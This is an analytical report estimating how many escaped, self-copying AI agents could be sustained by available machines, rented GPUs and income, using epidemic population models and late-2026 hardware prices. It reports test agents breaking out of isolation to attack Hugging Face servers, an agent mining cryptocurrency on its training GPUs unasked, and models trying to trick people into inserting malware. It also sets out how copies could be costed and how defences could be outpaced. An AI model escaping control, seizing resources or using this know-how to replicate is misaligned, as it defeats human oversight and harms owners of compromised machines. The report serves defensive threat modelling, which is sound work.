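# Compute, money and machines as limits on the number of escaped AI agents

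## Why compute, money and machines limit a population of escaped AI agents

An escaped AI agent is an AI system that runs on machines its developer does not control and that no operator can switch off. If such an agent copied itself, each copy would need a machine, and someone would have to pay for that machine, knowingly or not. The supply of suitable machines, and of money to rent them, therefore limits how many copies could run at once. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study how far a disease can spread through a population in which only some people can still catch it, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

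### What a copy is and what it occupies

These AI systems are built around large language models, programs that take in text and produce more text one fragment at a time. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that store what it learned in training. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. An agent is a model that software connects to tools and calls repeatedly, so that it can take a series of steps towards a goal. Those steps can include reading email, browsing the web, writing code and operating other software, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

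Inference takes a lot of fast memory because the model's weights have to stay there while it runs. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, needs 100 gigabytes for the weights alone, plus working memory for the task. Most office laptops have a fraction of that. The usual hardware is a server with several GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel). A host is a machine with enough memory and processing power to run the model.

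A copy is one running instance of an agent, with its own task and its own memory of what it has done. Several copies can share one set of weights on one host machine, because the weights don't change while the model runs. Each copy still needs its own working memory and a share of processor time. An analyst who counts hosts must therefore also estimate how many copies each host runs.

Ordinary malicious software costs far less to run than an AI agent. A computer worm, for example, is a small file that runs on almost any machine with the right flaw and adds almost nothing to the owner's electricity bill. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, draws this contrast in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), an essay that also appeared in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Unlike almost all other software, language models cost a meaningful amount of money for each extra copy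 that runs, and Ball calls this "the sole intrinsic thing about AI that prevents agents from truly infinite self-replication". He thinks the other limits will have to come from people and institutions.

An agent usually runs across three different computers, which complicates any count of escaped agents. One runs the software loop that drives the agent, one executes the agent's commands, and one runs the model. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, made this distinction. Another commenter added that the loop could move elsewhere while the weights stay put, as long as the loop can still get inference from the server that holds them. A cheap machine that runs only the loop, or only the commands, is a dependent machine. An escaped agent could occupy thousands of these and still have no host, and whoever runs the model could stop every copy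 by cutting off access.

### The vocabulary of epidemics

When measles reaches a school where no child has had the disease or the vaccine, all the children are susceptible. Those who catch it are infected and can pass it on. Those who recover are immune for life, and epidemiologists call them removed because they no longer take part in the spread. The reproduction number, written R0, is the average number of children one sick child infects while everyone else is still susceptible. For measles, the usual textbook range is 12 to 18.

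Suppose a child with measles infects an average of 15 others in a school where nobody is immune. Once half the school has had measles, half of a sick child's contacts are immune, and the average falls to seven or eight. When only one child in fifteen is still susceptible, each case produces one more on average, and the outbreak then shrinks even if nobody intervenes. The disease is as contagious as on the first day, but most of the children it could infect have already had it.

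R0 also depends on how long each case can infect others. If sick children went home after half as many days at school, each would infect about half as many others. For agents, this time depends on the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders find and shut down in a given period.

Carrying capacity, written K, is a term from ecology. Rabbits on an island multiply until grass runs short, and the population settles near the number at which births and deaths balance. The rabbits persist because the grass grows back, whereas measles in a closed school dies out when too few children are left to infect. Ball also draws on ecology when he compares self-supporting agents to a new species entering an ecosystem.

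| Term | Meaning for escaped agents | Where the likeness to disease is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Hosts that agents could still obtain by renting or by intrusion, together with the money that could pay for them | People do not become susceptible because somebody has cash |
| Infected | Hosts that run at least one copy | One host can carry many copies |
| Removed | Copies that defenders have found and shut down | A cleaned machine with the same flaw is susceptible again |
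| Reproduction number (R0) | New copies that one copy sets up before its removal, while hosts are plentiful | An agent may choose when to copy itself |
| Carrying capacity (K) | Copies at which gains and losses balance because resources run short | Measles confers immunity; a rented machine goes back on the market |

### The pool: machines to rent, machines to seize, and money

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology. He told Gulf News, in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, that an AI system that got onto outside hardware would have nobody to turn it off, because it would either be paying for the service itself or running at the expense of people who didn't know it was there. He said it might then hack more hardware or find money, for instance in Bitcoin.

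An escaped agent can get servers openly by renting them. Cloud companies and many smaller sellers rent out GPU servers by the hour to customers who have an account and a means of payment. The agent needs money and has to get past whatever checks the seller makes on new customers, but it does not have to break through the machine's security. As long as the bill is paid, the seller has little commercial reason to look more closely at the customer.

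An agent would pay no rent for a machine it broke into, because the owner pays for the hardware and power. But the machine would have to be powerful enough to run the model, reachable over a network and vulnerable to intrusion, and the owner would have to miss the heavy load on expensive processors. Palisade Research has shown agents copying themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines in a laboratory. The Decoder reported this result in *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, with the caveat that agents in the wild would have to find powerful enough machines themselves.

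Some cases fit both routes. If an agent takes over a company's cloud account and starts servers on it, the servers are rented, but the company pays for them. Sorting hosts by who pays is the simplest way to avoid counting the same server twice. A hijacked account then counts as an intrusion, and better account security protects against it.

Money, the remaining part of the pool, matters because an agent can use it to rent machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao and two colleagues, is the fullest treatment of the idea of a self-supporting agent. The project's web page describes an "economic loop" in which an agent earns revenue, receives payments, stores the funds and spends them on inference, computing power, storage and transaction fees. An agent can also buy inference directly from a company that runs models for customers, but it then has no host of its own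 and depends on the seller being willing to keep serving it.

Agents can also turn machines into money. Live Science reported in *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* that ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used GPUs set aside for its own training to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The researchers attributed the behaviour to a side effect of training by reward. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity. ROME stayed on its developers' machines throughout, so it was not an escaped agent, but the case is relevant to population estimates. A seized GPU that mines at full load can't run a copy of the agent at the same time, so an estimate should count it as either a host or a source of income, not both.

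### Why money behaves differently from hosts

The supply of machines that escaped agents can break into is limited at any given time. Suppose 2,000 vulnerable machines could run a given model. Once copies occupy 500, at most 1,500 remain for further copies. If owners then secure another 1,000, at most 500 remain, and copies fill them sooner. The supply grows as people install new servers and researchers discover new flaws, but occupying a machine doesn't add to it.

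Income keeps arriving, so agents can use it to replace rented copies that defenders shut down. Suppose the agents together earn $20,000 a day and a rented host costs $50 a day for each copy it runs (both figures are invented for illustration). They can then keep 400 copies running for as long as the income lasts. If defenders shut down 100 copies and the income holds steady, the agents can pay for 100 replacements the next day. Shutting down copies reduces the number of rented copies the agents can afford only if it also cuts their income, for instance because those copies were doing the paid work. Securing a vulnerable machine, by contrast, leaves one fewer machine for agents to take over, however much they earn.

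A theft falls between the two. At the same price, $1 million in stolen money buys 20,000 copy-days, enough to run 400 copies for 50 days or 20 copies for nearly three years, and then the money is gone. Readers therefore can't learn much about K from a single large sum in a news report unless they divide it by the time it has to last.

Income is still limited. If each copy earned more than it cost, the agents could spend the surplus on more copies, which would then compete for the same work. Ball expects this on gig-work platforms, where he thinks agents would bid the price down until the pay covered only their own subsistence. The population would reach its economic carrying capacity when one more copy could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Ball says he does not know where that point lies. In some futures he considers, operating independently is not very profitable and such agents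 are few, while in others they spread at enormous scale.

### How things stand in late 2026

In the best-documented incident so far, agents reached another company's production systems without drawing on the pool at all. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), agents running on these models got past the controls meant to isolate them and onto the public internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its dataset-server workers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and began containment. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving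 the research model's family and locked the weights, though they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

About 1,200 agents in separate test environments took part in unsanctioned communication over 7–13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes the outside inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had started these copies itself as part of its evaluation, so the figure does not measure population growth and is no evidence about R0. The Hugging Face machines were dependent machines in the terms above, because the agents used them to execute commands.

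Ball writes that the weights kept running on OpenAI's own hardware, and that the agents neither copied them nor tried to obtain replacement computing power. OpenAI's account fits this, since the company stopped the models by shutting down work in its own environment. Before the technical report came out, *But have the weights left the server* demanded proof that no copy was running elsewhere. Several commenters thought such a copy unlikely, because developers guard the servers that hold weights much more closely than the ones where agents execute code. The post's author replied that a company in this position should have to prove that no such copy exists. That seems the right standard for future incidents, even though nothing suggests a copy is running elsewhere in this case.

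Ball distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. The July agents were rogue because they broke into another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. They were not sovereign, because someone at OpenAI could, as a last resort, have found the machines and shut them down. Ball calls an agent sovereign if it pays its own bills and its weights are not in any single place where a human could shut it down. He takes the idea from Qu and colleagues, who also sort such agents into four levels. An agent could be sovereign without being rogue if it supported itself by selling honest services, and Ball says he has met people who intend to release sovereign agents on purpose. He writes that today's frontier systems "may well possess these capabilities already", but this is a judgement, and he cites no test of it.

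Oliver Sourbut makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), which uses the Hugging Face attack as its running example. He separates breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He wrote on 9 October that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, while full escape and infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". An agent that breaks out gets outside its test environment, but it would have to find its own hosts only if it escaped fully.

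People still argue over whether "rogue" is the right word. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what they had been trained to do inside an extremely lax sandbox. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended the word to Scientific American, saying it describes behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply malicious goals. Estimating K doesn't require settling this dispute, because a copy occupies a host whatever its motives.

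An agent can also do harm without escaping. In August, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported that models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. The size of the pool limits the number of escaped copies, which is different from limiting the damage any one agent can do.

Searches of the news up to 30 November 2026 found no documented case of an escaped agent sustaining itself on machines it had rented or seized, though they covered November less thoroughly than earlier months. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, published on 30 November by the blogger Micah Miner, sorts the year's headlines into the breach of containment at OpenAI, misconfigured evaluations involving Anthropic, misplaced trust between a coding agent and its host machine, and a controlled study with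 decoy systems. None of these involved a self-supporting agent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. This was still only a warning when Tom's Hardware repeated it in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*.

An escaped agent that paid its bills and caused no trouble would give journalists little to report, so the lack of a known case is only limited evidence that none exists. It also means there is no observed population to estimate R0 or K from. Any estimate has to be based on what copies cost, what they could earn and how many machines could run them.

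## Choosing a population model and finding its ceiling

Estimating the number of copies from figures for costs, income and machines requires a population model. Researchers have used such models for software since 1991, when Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted a standard epidemic model to computer viruses. They modelled a network of machines that exchanged programs, and concluded that even an imperfect defence could prevent widespread infection if the virus spread slowly enough compared with how fast machines were cleaned.

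Their follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), drew on incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many spread too slowly to sustain themselves. A program that copies itself in a laboratory can still fail to persist outside one, and the same may be true of AI agents.

### The simplest model, step by step

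Suppose that N hosts could run the model, that each has room for one copy, and that I of them run one now. Each copy would set up b new copies a day if every host it tried were free. It picks hosts at random, so a share I/N of its attempts land on hosts that already run a copy and achieve nothing. Together the copies therefore add bI(1 - I/N) new copies a day. Defenders meanwhile shut down a share g of the running copies each day, which removes gI. The net result is:

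change in I per day = bI(1 - I/N) - gI

While copies are rare, I/N is close to zero and almost every attempt finds a free host. A copy survives for 1/g days on average and sets up b others per day, so R0 = b/g. The population grows from small numbers if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Growth stops when additions equal removals. Dividing both by I gives b(1 - I/N) = g, and solving for I gives the ceiling:

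K = N(1 - 1/R0)

With 2,000 hosts, b = 0.3 and g = 0.1, R0 is 3 and K is 1,333. These inputs are invented, as are all figures in this section that don't come from a named study. A population that starts from one copy doubles about every three and a half days at first and reaches half its ceiling after about five weeks. If each host can run four copies, the analyst multiplies the number of occupied hosts by four at the end.

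R0 has a large effect on the ceiling only when it is low. In the example, doubling the removal rate halves R0 to 1.5 and halves the ceiling to 667. If R0 were 40, the same change would lower the ceiling only from 97.5% of hosts to 95%. For a fast-spreading agent, almost all the uncertainty about K therefore comes from uncertainty about N.

Even with an R0 above 1, one escaped copy may fail to start a population, because defenders may find it before it sets up another. In this model, the chance that a single copy's line dies out early is 1/R0, which is 1 in 3 here. With five independent first copies, the chance that all five lines die out early is 1 in 243.

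Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible-infected-susceptible, because a host that loses its copy becomes available again. This assumption holds for rented servers and for seized machines that keep their flaw, but not for machines whose owners fix the flaw after an intrusion. Suppose owners permanently secure half of the machines that defenders clean, while 20 newly vulnerable machines appear each day. The population can hold steady only if 20 machines also leave the pool each day. At a removal rate of 0.1 a day, that happens at 20/(0.5 × 0.1) = 400 copies. R0 doesn't appear in this formula, but it must stay high enough for copies to keep reaching the new machines.

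The removal rate may also rise as the population grows. Kephart and White had noticed that surprisingly few machines in well-protected businesses were infected, and they suggested that finding one infected machine led people to check its neighbours. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, likewise judged central reporting and response within an organisation to be an effective defence. Similarly, finding one escaped agent could expose others that share its payment account. If every 100 running copies added one percentage point to the daily removal rate, the ceiling in the example would fall from 1,333 to 800.

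Overworked defenders produce the opposite effect. Suppose a team can shut down 50 copies a day, however many are running. With the same 2,000 hosts and b = 0.3, a population below about 184 copies dies out, while a larger one settles at about 1,816. The team could therefore wipe out an early population but fail to contain a later one, so an estimate of K should include the assumed number of shutdowns a day.

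### How much protection makes the population shrink

Suppose defenders make a share v of all hosts impossible to obtain, and copies keep trying hosts at random. A share v of their attempts then fails, so the reproduction number falls to R0(1 - v). It drops below 1 once v exceeds the vaccination threshold, 1 - 1/R0, which is 67% of hosts for an R0 of 3. Protecting fewer hosts still lowers the ceiling, to N(1 - v - 1/R0). Securing 40% of the 2,000 hosts would lower it from 1,333 to 533.

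Many safeguards only make each attempt less likely to succeed. *Bio-Inspired Framework for Allocation of Protection Resources in Cyber-Physical Networks* (2015) treats preventive measures in general this way, as reducing the rate at which an infection reaches a machine, and treats corrective measures as acting after it arrives. In the model above, preventive measures lower b and corrective measures raise g.

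Epidemiologists call such protection leaky. If it blocks a share e of attempts on each protected host, the reproduction number falls to R0(1 - ev), and the threshold rises to (1 - 1/R0)/e. With an R0 of 3 and a safeguard that blocks 80% of attempts, defenders would have to cover 83% of hosts. If the safeguard blocked less than 67%, even covering every host would not stop the spread.

The difference is much larger when R0 is high. If R0 is 40, excluding 80% of hosts completely or giving every host a safeguard that blocks 80% of attempts cuts the initial reproduction number to 8. But exclusion leaves a ceiling of 17.5% of hosts, while the leaky safeguard leaves one of 87.5%. Hosts behind a leaky safeguard can still be taken over, and copies that survive for a long time can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one in ten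 will succeed 89% of the time. Attempts often aren't independent, because a patch that defeats an attack once will probably defeat it again. An analyst should therefore ask whether a safeguard fails at random or fails on particular hosts.

### A ceiling set by money

For rented hosts there is a second ceiling:

K = Y/c

Here Y is the agents' total income per day after every expense except running the copies, and c is the cost of running one copy for a day. With the earlier example's income of $20,000 a day and cost of $50 per copy, K is 400.

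In this formula, removals lower the ceiling only by adding to costs. If each shutdown wastes $100 in prepaid rent and set-up work, and defenders remove a tenth of the copies each day, each running copy costs an extra $10 a day on average. The ceiling then falls from 400 copies to 333. Doubling the removal rate would lower it to 286, if income stayed the same.

A rented copy needs both a server on offer and the money to pay for it, so the tighter of the two ceilings binds. If sellers would supply only 250 suitable servers to such customers, income for 400 copies supports 250. If they would supply 1,000, the limit is 400. Seized hosts need no rent, so they come on top:

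K = seized hosts + the smaller of (rentable hosts, Y/c)

Both host figures should already allow for removals, as N(1 - 1/R0) does. With 300 copies on seized hosts and 400 on rented ones, the total is 700. Each part can also increase the other. For example, if each copy on a seized host earned an extra $20 a day, the combined $6,000 a day would pay for another 120 rented copies, provided the servers were available. Seized machines that mine cryptocurrency count only towards Y.

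### The conditions for a self-sovereign agent

In their April 2026 paper, Qu and colleagues set two conditions for an agent to persist without a sponsor. Its expected revenue must at least cover its operating cost, which they divide into inference, outside tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. New copies must also come online faster than others take them down.

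The revenue condition corresponds to a money ceiling of at least one copy. Y is revenue minus the cost of tools, fees and failed attempts, and c is the remaining cost. An agent that runs its own model on a rented GPU server pays for inference through the rent, so an analyst should not add inference as a separate cost.

The takedown condition is b(1 - I/N) > g in the notation above. While copies are rare, this is the same as an R0 above 1. As the pool fills, new copies appear more slowly until the two rates are equal at K. Qu and colleagues leave out this slowdown, so an analyst can use their inequality to determine whether a population could grow, but not how large it would become.

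Money also links the two conditions because, in the paper's account, an agent reproduces once its savings exceed a "replication budget". Suppose each copy earns $10 a day after costs and a new copy needs $500 to start. Each copy can then pay for a new one every 50 days, and the population grows only if copies survive longer than that on average. An agent that only breaks even meets the revenue condition but can never replace a lost copy from its earnings.

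The paper arranges agents in four levels according to how far they meet these conditions.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it | Meaning for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, machines and money | Ending the process or revoking its credentials | None independent of the sponsor |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold funds and cover its own operating costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its balance | Money for a copy, but no replacement |
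| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up new copies and pass on its memory and access keys | Takedowns that outpace new copies | R0 above 1 |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its strategies, tools and code | The same, against an agent that adapts | Income and b may hold up as defences change |

Dividing total income by cost per copy assumes that copies pool their money. Qu and colleagues describe copies with separate wallets, one shared wallet, or separate wallets that pay a kind of tax to the developer. With separate wallets, a copy that earns too little stops even while others hold a surplus, so the population can settle below Y/c. A tax takes income out of the system. A shared wallet lets strong earners support weak ones, but it also lets a developer hinder every copy by withdrawing the funds.

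The paper also addresses the objection that cloud companies and governments could simply prevent such agents. It argues that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence", since agents can spread across providers and countries and hold funds in cryptocurrency. In the model, controls reduce prevalence at first by lowering K, but K reaches zero once protection passes the threshold or a copy can no longer earn enough to cover its costs. The claim therefore depends on how much of the market stays open, which the paper doesn't estimate.

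### What R0 means in studies of spreading prompts

No one has measured R0 for agents that copy their own weights. The closest experiments are on malicious instructions that spread between agents, and their figures can be misleading if applied unchanged to self-copying agents.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on an isolated network running OpenClaw, an open-source system for personal AI agents. Success rates ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the language model behind the agent. The paper then projected the spread through 40,000 agents, roughly the number in use. In the projection, each infected agent contacts five others per interaction cycle, and operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the instructions again, as in the SIS model.

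Only prompts spread in this work. The model weights stayed where they were, and each infected agent kept using computing power that its owner supplied. The 40,000 agents are therefore software that could be subverted, and their number doesn't indicate how many machines could host an escaped model.

The paper's graphs use the label "R0" for the number of new infections an infected agent causes per cycle, which is five contacts multiplied by the success rate, or 2.0 to 4.2. R0 usually means the total number an infected agent causes before clean-up, while uninfected agents are plentiful. At 5% removal per cycle, an infected agent lasts 20 cycles on average, so that total is 40 to 84. The paper doesn't use the per-cycle figure for the epidemic threshold, but calculates a separate ratio of 21 to 32.

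| Quantity | Value | Vaccination threshold it implies |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per cycle (labelled "R0" in the graphs) | 2.0 to 4.2 | 50% to 76% |
| The paper's own threshold ratio | 21 to 32 | 95% to 97% |
| New infections before removal | 40 to 84 | about 98% to 99% |

Nearly all agents need protection, but someone who read the graph label as R0 in the usual sense would conclude that protecting about three-quarters of them was enough.

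The lower two rows differ because of timing. Dividing by the removal rate assumes that operators clean only agents that were infected before the cycle began. The paper converts both rates to continuous time, which in effect lets operators catch new infections within the same cycle. This makes little difference at 5% removal. But with one contact per cycle, a 63% success rate and half of infected agents cleaned each cycle, the paper's ratio is about 0.7 and the infection dies out, while plain division gives 1.26 and the infection persists. An analyst can avoid the problem by using a time step short enough that only a few per cent of copies disappear in each step.

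AgentWorm also shows the difference between leaky and complete protection. On four of the models, the strictest written safety instructions cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts and 5% removal, that would lower the ceiling only from 98.5% of agents to 97.3%. Confining the agents' tools to an isolated container cut the success rate to zero, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could parse enabled this setting. They expect real spread to be slower than their projection, partly because people would notice suspicious requests and not every agent runs with default settings.

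Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* why a success rate alone isn't enough to calculate R0. Their September model covers agents that pick up an unsafe plan from another agent's messages or unfinished work, again with no change in weights. Each agent session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. R0 is the number of times an infected session passes its state on before it recovers or someone contains it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the plan.

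Wu and colleagues measured something close to the second factor, the chance of adoption. Across four models and 20 scenarios, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited an unsafe task already under way. R0 also depends on how many times each session passes its state on. With a 95% chance of adoption and one pass, R0 is 0.95, while a 40% chance and five passes give an R0 of 2. Wu and colleagues did not measure contact or recovery rates in a running system, and they say that R0 still needs to be estimated for each deployment.

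Their model also allows for several types of agent that infect one another at different rates, which is useful for modelling rented and seized hosts. Suppose each copy sets up on average 0.7 copies on its own type of host and 0.5 on the other. With both types available, R0 is 1.2 and the population can sustain itself. If either type were closed off, R0 would fall to 0.7 and the population would die out.

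*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measured how many others each infected AI assistant infected as an outbreak progressed. It simulated groups of people whose assistants read and wrote shared files. Malicious text in a file entered an assistant's memory, and the assistant later copied it into new files. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, those infected in the first 15 time steps infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in steps 16 to 30 infected 0.41 to 0.94 on average, because fewer uninfected assistants remained.

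The factor (1 - I/N) represents this effect. However, the data are limited, with three runs and only 19 to 30 early infections per model. Assistants infected late also had less time to infect others before the run ended, which exaggerates the fall.

Spread was very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. For the same average, uneven spread makes an outbreak more likely to die out early. Assistants running Kimi-K2.6 each infected 2.1 others on average in the early stage. At that rate, the simplest population model gives an outbreak that starts from one case a 47% chance of dying out, and a standard calculation with the unevenness fitted to the Kimi-K2.6 runs gives 68%. One assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of the average and the unevenness, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If escaped agents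 spread as unevenly, defenders would gain most from finding the few copies that set up most of the others.

Infected files also remained infectious after the assistants stopped spreading them. One file infected readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or through later files, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. The equivalent for an escaped agent would be a stored set of weights that a person or another program could use to start new copies after defenders had shut down every running one. The equation at the start of this section doesn't include such a store, so a population that reaches zero stays there.

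### Where the disease analogy fails

A virus can't target unvaccinated people, so some of a sick person's contacts are with protected people and don't spread the disease. This is why protecting part of a population slows an epidemic and can end it. An agent might instead find unprotected targets by consulting a list of sellers that don't vet their customers, or by searching for machines with a particular flaw.

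Suppose copies always know which unprotected hosts are free. They then waste no attempts, and each sets up b new copies a day until those hosts run out. If b exceeds g, the population fills nearly all N(1 - v) unprotected hosts, and copies quickly refill any host that a shutdown frees. The table compares the two cases for 2,000 hosts and an R0 of 3.

| Share of hosts fully protected | Ceiling with random attempts | Ceiling with perfect search |
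|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 533 | 1,200 |
| 60% | 133 | 800 |
| 70% | 0 | 600 |
| 90% | 0 | 200 |

With random attempts, protecting 40% of hosts also slows early growth, so the population doubles about every nine days instead of every three and a half. Early growth doesn't slow with perfect search. The vaccination threshold also disappears, because each protected host lowers the ceiling by one host and the population survives until every host is protected.

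Real agents would fall between the two columns. Sellers of computing power advertise, so renting is probably closer to perfect search. Finding vulnerable machines takes more trial and error. The two studies that traced spread through a population don't show where agents would fall, because AgentWorm's projection assumed uniform mixing, and in *Share-Borne AI Virus* the users' tasks determined which assistant read which file. Until someone tests how well agents can search, an estimate should give both ceilings.

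A further difference is that measles can't create new children to infect, whereas agents that pay for servers give sellers a reason to install more. Suppose identity checks covered 90% of the 2,000 hosts, all of them rentable, and left 200 open to agents whose income could pay for 400. Those agents would have $10,000 a day that they couldn't spend on hosting. Sellers without checks could raise their prices, and if rent doubled to $100 a day for each copy, the agents' $20,000 a day would support only the 200 copies already running. Those sellers could also buy more machines, and the population would then grow towards 400 even though every check at the other sellers still worked.

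## Working out what one copy costs to run

The money ceiling, K = Y/c, depends on c, the cost of running one copy for a day. To estimate c, an analyst chooses a model, finds how much memory its weights need, adds working memory for each task, and chooses hardware that holds both. Multiplying the hourly rent by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives the yearly cost of a host. Dividing that by the number of copies the host runs gives the yearly cost of one copy, and dividing again by 365 gives c.

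An agent that escaped with its own weights would have to run its own model. One that couldn't take its weights might instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Palisade Research's laboratory result, describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had no access to their own weights, installed those of Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, so the costs below are for open-weight models.

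### Memory for the weights

The memory a model needs for its weights is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes that store each one. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB, 27 GB or 13.5 GB respectively. Lower precision saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely, which can make the model less accurate.

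Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step). *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, a setup guide from vLLM, an open-source project for running models, describes a Xiaomi model with 1.02 trillion parameters. Its router chooses 8 of 384 experts for each token, so only 42 billion parameters take part in the calculation.

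All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. According to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out GPUs, active parameters determine how much computation each token takes, and total parameters determine how many GPUs to rent. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's parameters take up 1,020 GB at 8-bit precision, but an analyst who counted only the active ones would allow 42 GB. Software can keep some experts in a computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

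### Working memory for each task

A model stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each copy needs its own. At 0.1 MB per token, the figure assumed throughout this section, a copy that holds 100,000 tokens of instructions, documents and past actions needs 10 GB of memory on top of the weights.

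The true figure varies a lot between models. In MiMo-V2.5-Pro, six of every seven layers attend to only the latest 128 tokens, and Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* claims this design cuts the cache nearly sevenfold.

### What a host costs in late 2026

The three cases below use data-centre GPUs made by Nvidia. Air and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. At 16-bit precision, the weights leave 26 GB free. Air and colleagues put the GPU's rent at $1 to $2 an hour, or $8,760 to $17,520 a year.

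The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. Its weights filled about 119 GB, roughly one byte per parameter, and the model ran on two H100s with 80 GB each. At $5 to $8 an hour for the pair, the host costs $43,800 to $70,080 a year.

vLLM specifies eight H200s for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Each has 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB, which leaves about 100 GB after the weights are loaded. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $4.61 an hour for one H200 in November 2026. Eight cost $36.88 an hour, or about $323,000 a year.

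| Model | Hardware | Memory left after weights | Yearly cost at Air and colleagues' prices | Yearly cost at November medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | 26 GB at 16-bit | $8,760–17,520 | $17,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | about 41 GB | $43,800–70,080 | $69,000 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 8 H200s | about 100 GB | not covered | $323,000 |

The November medians are still barely within Air and colleagues' ranges from May. The A100 median may also be too low for this purpose, because it includes 40 GB cards, which can't hold the 27-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. The three hosts cost about $47, $188 and $885 per day.

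Individual sellers' prices vary far more than these medians suggest. Sarı found H200 listings from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour. At those prices, the MiMo host would cost between $146,000 and $966,000 a year. The cheapest listing may not have any machines available. On 5 November, sellers' catalogues showed confirmed availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of those for the newer B300. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April.

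Sellers also discount spare capacity that they can take back at any time. Sarı reports a typical discount of 46% for the group that includes the A100, which would lower the cost of that host to about $9,100 a year. For an escaped agent, losing such a machine has the same effect as a shutdown by defenders. The wasted rent would be small, though, because replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, and an hour on an A100 costs less than $2.

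GPU rents rose in 2026, while the price of inference bought by the token fell. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an October article in Russian that relies on the same data firm, gives 143% and 54%. In mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions but $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the transaction price, the two-H100 host costs $48,000 a year. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) that token prices fell nearly 60% between May and November.

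### Consumer cards and the largest models

Some models fit on gaming graphics cards. In a 2025 analysis cited by Air and colleagues, the research institute Epoch AI put the limit at about 40 billion parameters for the generation of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card. The card has 32 GB of memory, so a model of that size fits only if each weight takes less than a byte. At 4-bit precision, the weights take 20 GB, which leaves 12 GB for working memory.

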